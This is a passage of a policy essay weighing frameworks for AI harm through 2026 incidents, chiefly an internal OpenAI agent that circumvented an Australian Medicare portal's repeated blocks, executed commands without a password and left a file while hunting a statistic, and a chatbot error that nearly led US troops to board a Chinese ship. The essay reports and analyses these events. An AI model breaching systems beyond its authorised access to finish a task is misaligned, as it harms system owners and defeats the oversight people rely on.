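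California is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because one governor decided on several kinds of bill within two weeks. On 29 September 2025 Gavin Newsom signed the state's law on catastrophic risk. On 13 October he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. The critics would have predicted that the catastrophic risk law would pass and the workers' bill would fail, but the chatbot law passed too, and Newsom objected to the workers' bill because it placed broad, unfocused requirements on businesses.

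## Harms that fit more than one framing

Newsom could deal with catastrophic risk and automated dismissal in separate bills because each bill had a fairly clear subject. Two incidents from 2026 are harder to classify. That spring, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In June, an AI agent broke into an Australian government health website, although nobody had asked it to hack.

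### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model an ordinary question about how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this model lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get data from a national health institute, the model tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that the portal repeatedly blocked the model, which got round the blocks. The model made the server carry out its commands without a password, read internal program files and left a file of its own behind.

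The breach exposed much less about patients than the word "Medicare" suggests. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held "aggregated medical statistics" and the agent had seen no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the agent took login credentials. OpenAI said in its first email to the government that it had found no evidence of this, but Stanciuc, writing after the company's public apology, says the agent did take them. OpenAI's models also got into systems at Victoria's health department and a crime-statistics bureau in New South Wales, in both cases using exposed keys or passwords.

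The concerns of existential risk researchers are the most relevant to the agent's behaviour. Unlike the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare task itself involved no hacking, so it is better evidence that an agent may treat a security barrier as one more obstacle to finishing its work. The agent was looking for a spending figure, so the case isn't evidence of a drive for power. Closer monitoring of models in training, which these researchers want, would address the problem directly. But a theory about machine goals can't explain why a public server ran commands from a stranger.

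A techno-optimist would point out that the damage was small and that the agent exposed a hole a criminal might have found. OpenAI has since offered Australia credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber-defence. Finding security holes is useful, but an organisation can hire a tester to do it. A tester asks permission first and reports holes promptly, whereas Services Australia, which runs the portal, heard nothing for almost three months.

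The break-in was a data breach, which the concept of surveillance doesn't cover, but the concept does apply to what the portal might have held. People who study surveillance often advise governments to keep as little information about individuals as they can, and this portal held only totals, so there were no patient records to lose. Medicalisation doesn't apply, even though the agent was researching medicines, because nobody redefined a problem as a medical one. Alienation doesn't apply either, unless one counts the security analysts' overnight work, which was common long before AI.

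Critical scholars can still explain the incident well without any of the three lenses. A company ran a model without its usual safeguards on the open internet and was slow to tell the people affected. Like the Hugging Face attack, the case falls just outside a strict definition of documented harm. This seems to be a fault in the definition, because the agencies were exposed to the model whether or not anyone could buy it.

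### The Chinese ship

Marcetic's example of the Chinese ship, which a chatbot had wrongly linked to a nuclear weapons programme, comes from the American war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that the analyst who used the chatbot worked at special operations command, and that armed troops were preparing to board when officials discovered the mistake.

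The story rests on four anonymous sources, and the phrase "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. People have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a stand-off, inspectors searched it and found none. That dispute did not lead to war, but the two governments had weeks to negotiate, whereas troops boarding a ship by force might have had minutes.

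| Framing | What it brings out | What it leaves out | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A military that tracks ships put one in the wrong category and nearly acted on it | Why the analyst believed the chatbot | Independent confirmation before anyone acts |
| Alienation | An analyst gave up the judgement that the job largely consists of | The danger to the crew and to everyone else | Time and authority for analysts to check the software |
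| Medicalisation | Nothing | The whole case | None |
| Techno-optimism | People corrected the error in time, and AI can sort more intelligence than analysts can read | How close the correction came to being too late | Better models and training, with no slowdown |
| Existential risk | An error could have set two nuclear powers fighting | The chatbot pursued no goal and escaped nobody's control | Strict limits on AI in decisions that could start a war |

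The surveillance row closely parallels the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, where an investigator didn't tell two of the police forces that the name came from software. In the ship case, officials also acted on a conclusion before they knew it came from a machine. A rule that every report must state which claims came from software would take little effort and would have helped in both cases.

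The charge of alienation is less well supported, because nobody has reported whether this analyst was short of time or just found the tool convenient. The techno-optimist remedy has a more obvious problem. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI (Slashdot, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026), but one such barrier, a last-minute check by officials, stopped the operation.

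### Catastrophe by accumulation

Most arguments about existential risk involve a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares this with an "accumulative" route on which AI causes many smaller harms. Fake news makes people distrust one another, cyber-attacks damage essential services, surveillance discourages dissent, and automation makes incomes less secure. None of these alone would destroy a society, but each can make the others worse. People who have lost their jobs and trust nobody are easier to manipulate, and a government they distrust will find it harder to respond to a cyber-attack. The society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

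A simple calculation shows how modest damage could add up. Suppose that a false report has to get past an analyst, a commander and a diplomat before it starts a war, and that each of them independently catches 90% of false reports. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

If haste and misplaced trust in software reduce each person's success to 70%, the share becomes

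0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 27 in 1,000.

Each person still catches most of the errors, but false reports are now 27 times as likely to get through. The increase could be even larger, because people who rely on the same chatbot may all make the same mistake.

Kasirzadeh's account gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about documented harms, and critical scholars a reason to take catastrophe seriously. But she illustrates it with an imagined scenario, which can't show how likely a collapse from accumulated harms is. Societies also repair damage. Detroit changed its rules after a wrongful arrest, and the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal. Harms will accumulate only if AI does damage faster than people can repair it, and no one has measured whether it does.

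Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, those who run companies and states have less reason to consider what everyone else wants. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely, since firms that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence, or even to secure what they need to live, without any AI system having disobeyed its owner.

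Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a state to one that can ignore its citizens because it lives on oil money. Some oil states do behave that way, but Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was already strong. Politicians also court pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because they vote. Voting rights might therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as governments keep respecting elections. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that governments would do so indefinitely, because soldiers and officials can now refuse illegal orders and an automated force might not.

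### Stretching the word "existential"

One objection to both accounts is that they stretch the word "existential" too far. An existential catastrophe is supposed to be irreversible, and societies have recovered from plague, dictatorship and world war. If anything that weakens a society counts as an existential risk, then so do inflation and bad schools, and the term no longer helps anyone decide which risks to address first.

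Gradual disempowerment can meet this objection in principle, because if people permanently lost all influence, humanity would lose its prospects too. Kulveit and colleagues still have to show that the loss would be permanent. Kasirzadeh's account is more vulnerable to the objection, because countries have survived many of the harms she lists. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord distinguishes an existential risk from a "risk factor", which makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. His example is war between great powers. In Ord's terms, the false report about the ship increased a risk factor, which is a serious charge even if the chatbot came nowhere near ending humanity.

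Some critical scholars would object for a different reason. Williams's six months in jail were a grave injustice whether or not wrongful arrests ever contribute to the collapse of a civilisation. If documented harms matter only as steps towards a catastrophe, then harms that don't contribute to one don't matter.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is built into society, since any AI future has to develop from those conditions.

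This is good advice for both incidents. It would lead an investigator to ask why an unsafeguarded model had access to the open internet, and why officials didn't know where an intelligence report came from. But the review is an incomplete assessment of the case for existential risk. It relies on a search of two academic databases in September 2024, before Kasirzadeh's journal article and Kulveit's paper came out, and it acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness, so the weakest papers in the sample don't count against it. The review also credits Marc Andreessen's political connections with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is odd because Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes.

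### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't belong to any of the three camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it changes at work. The delay would give people time to find faults and correct them by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and better security.

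They share the optimists' expectation of large benefits and the critics' concern about inequality and concentrated power, but they reject any policy that assumes superintelligence is imminent. They would make society more resilient, so that it can better absorb failures from any source, rather than try to confine powerful AI to a few companies.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had barely changed Danish pay or hours, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't contradict it, because they are advances in ability, which organisations may take years to exploit. The Medicare break-in is a bigger problem for their theory. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the agent did its damage before any customer had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to be especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous,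 but the Pentagon has hurried because its officials fear falling behind China. On the other hand, an ordinary human check saved the ship.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. Both sides agreed that a system that can do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile. They still disagree mainly about how soon such a system will exist and how quickly it would change the world.

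### Remedies in common and in conflict

Incident reporting has unusually wide support. It would give critical scholars a public record of harm and existential-risk researchers early warnings, and techno-optimists need it if they expect people to correct harms as they appear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that on 10 November Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose large fines. Developers will have to report serious incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems. The recommendation behind the reporting rule only advised the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

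A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem with the June break-in. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. A deadline could have shortened the 29 days, but shortening the time before OpenAI noticed would have required a duty to monitor agents as they run. The email also went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for another week. A government that requires reports would therefore also need to give companies a place to send them.

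The camps could still disagree about what must be reported. A rule limited to hacking and disobedient agents would miss a benefits model that ruins families while working exactly as officials intended. But if the rule covered every unfair decision, the regulator would receive so many reports that it might overlook one about a dangerous incident.

Liability works well when someone suffers a loss and can sue. Neither incident caused much loss, so damages would have given the organisations little reason to be more careful. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian review also raised the option of a "failure to prevent" offence. Britain has had one for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If Australia applied the idea to AI, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in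 or establish whether an AI agent can have intentions.

Outside audits also appeal to several camps, but auditors have to examine the organisation as well as the model. Tests of the analyst's chatbot could have shown how often it invents facts, but not whether anyone at special operations command would check its output. Military secrecy makes an audit of the organisation hard to arrange, and the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

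Nearly everyone in this dispute says they oppose concentrated power, but they propose different remedies. Critical scholars tend to favour competition law and stronger unions. Andreessen wants fewer rules, so that small companies can compete with large ones. People who fear a race to superintelligence also fear a single company controlling it, but breaking up the leading companies might add competitors to the race.

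Open models, which anyone can download and run, sharpen this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness because it spreads power and lets outsiders study the technology, and many critical scholars and techno-optimists agree. Existential-risk researchers point out that users can remove the safeguards and that no one can recall a model after its release. The Medicare case gives them some support, because OpenAI discovered the break-in by reviewing the records it kept of its agents, and a private person running an open model might not keep or review such records.

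The camps would also disagree about a pause in training more powerful models. A techno-optimist thinks it ruinous, while a critical scholar can think it pointless because it would not remove any biased model from service. A pause might have prevented the Medicare break-in, since that model was still in development, but it would not have affected the analyst's chatbot, which already existed.

The camps also compete for public money, and studying deceptive agents takes different training from examining a welfare algorithm. Some spending is useful whatever one believes about superintelligence. For example, securing the Medicare portal protects it from criminals as well as from AI agents. But such security would not have helped the Dutch parents, because their own government was running the software that harmed them.
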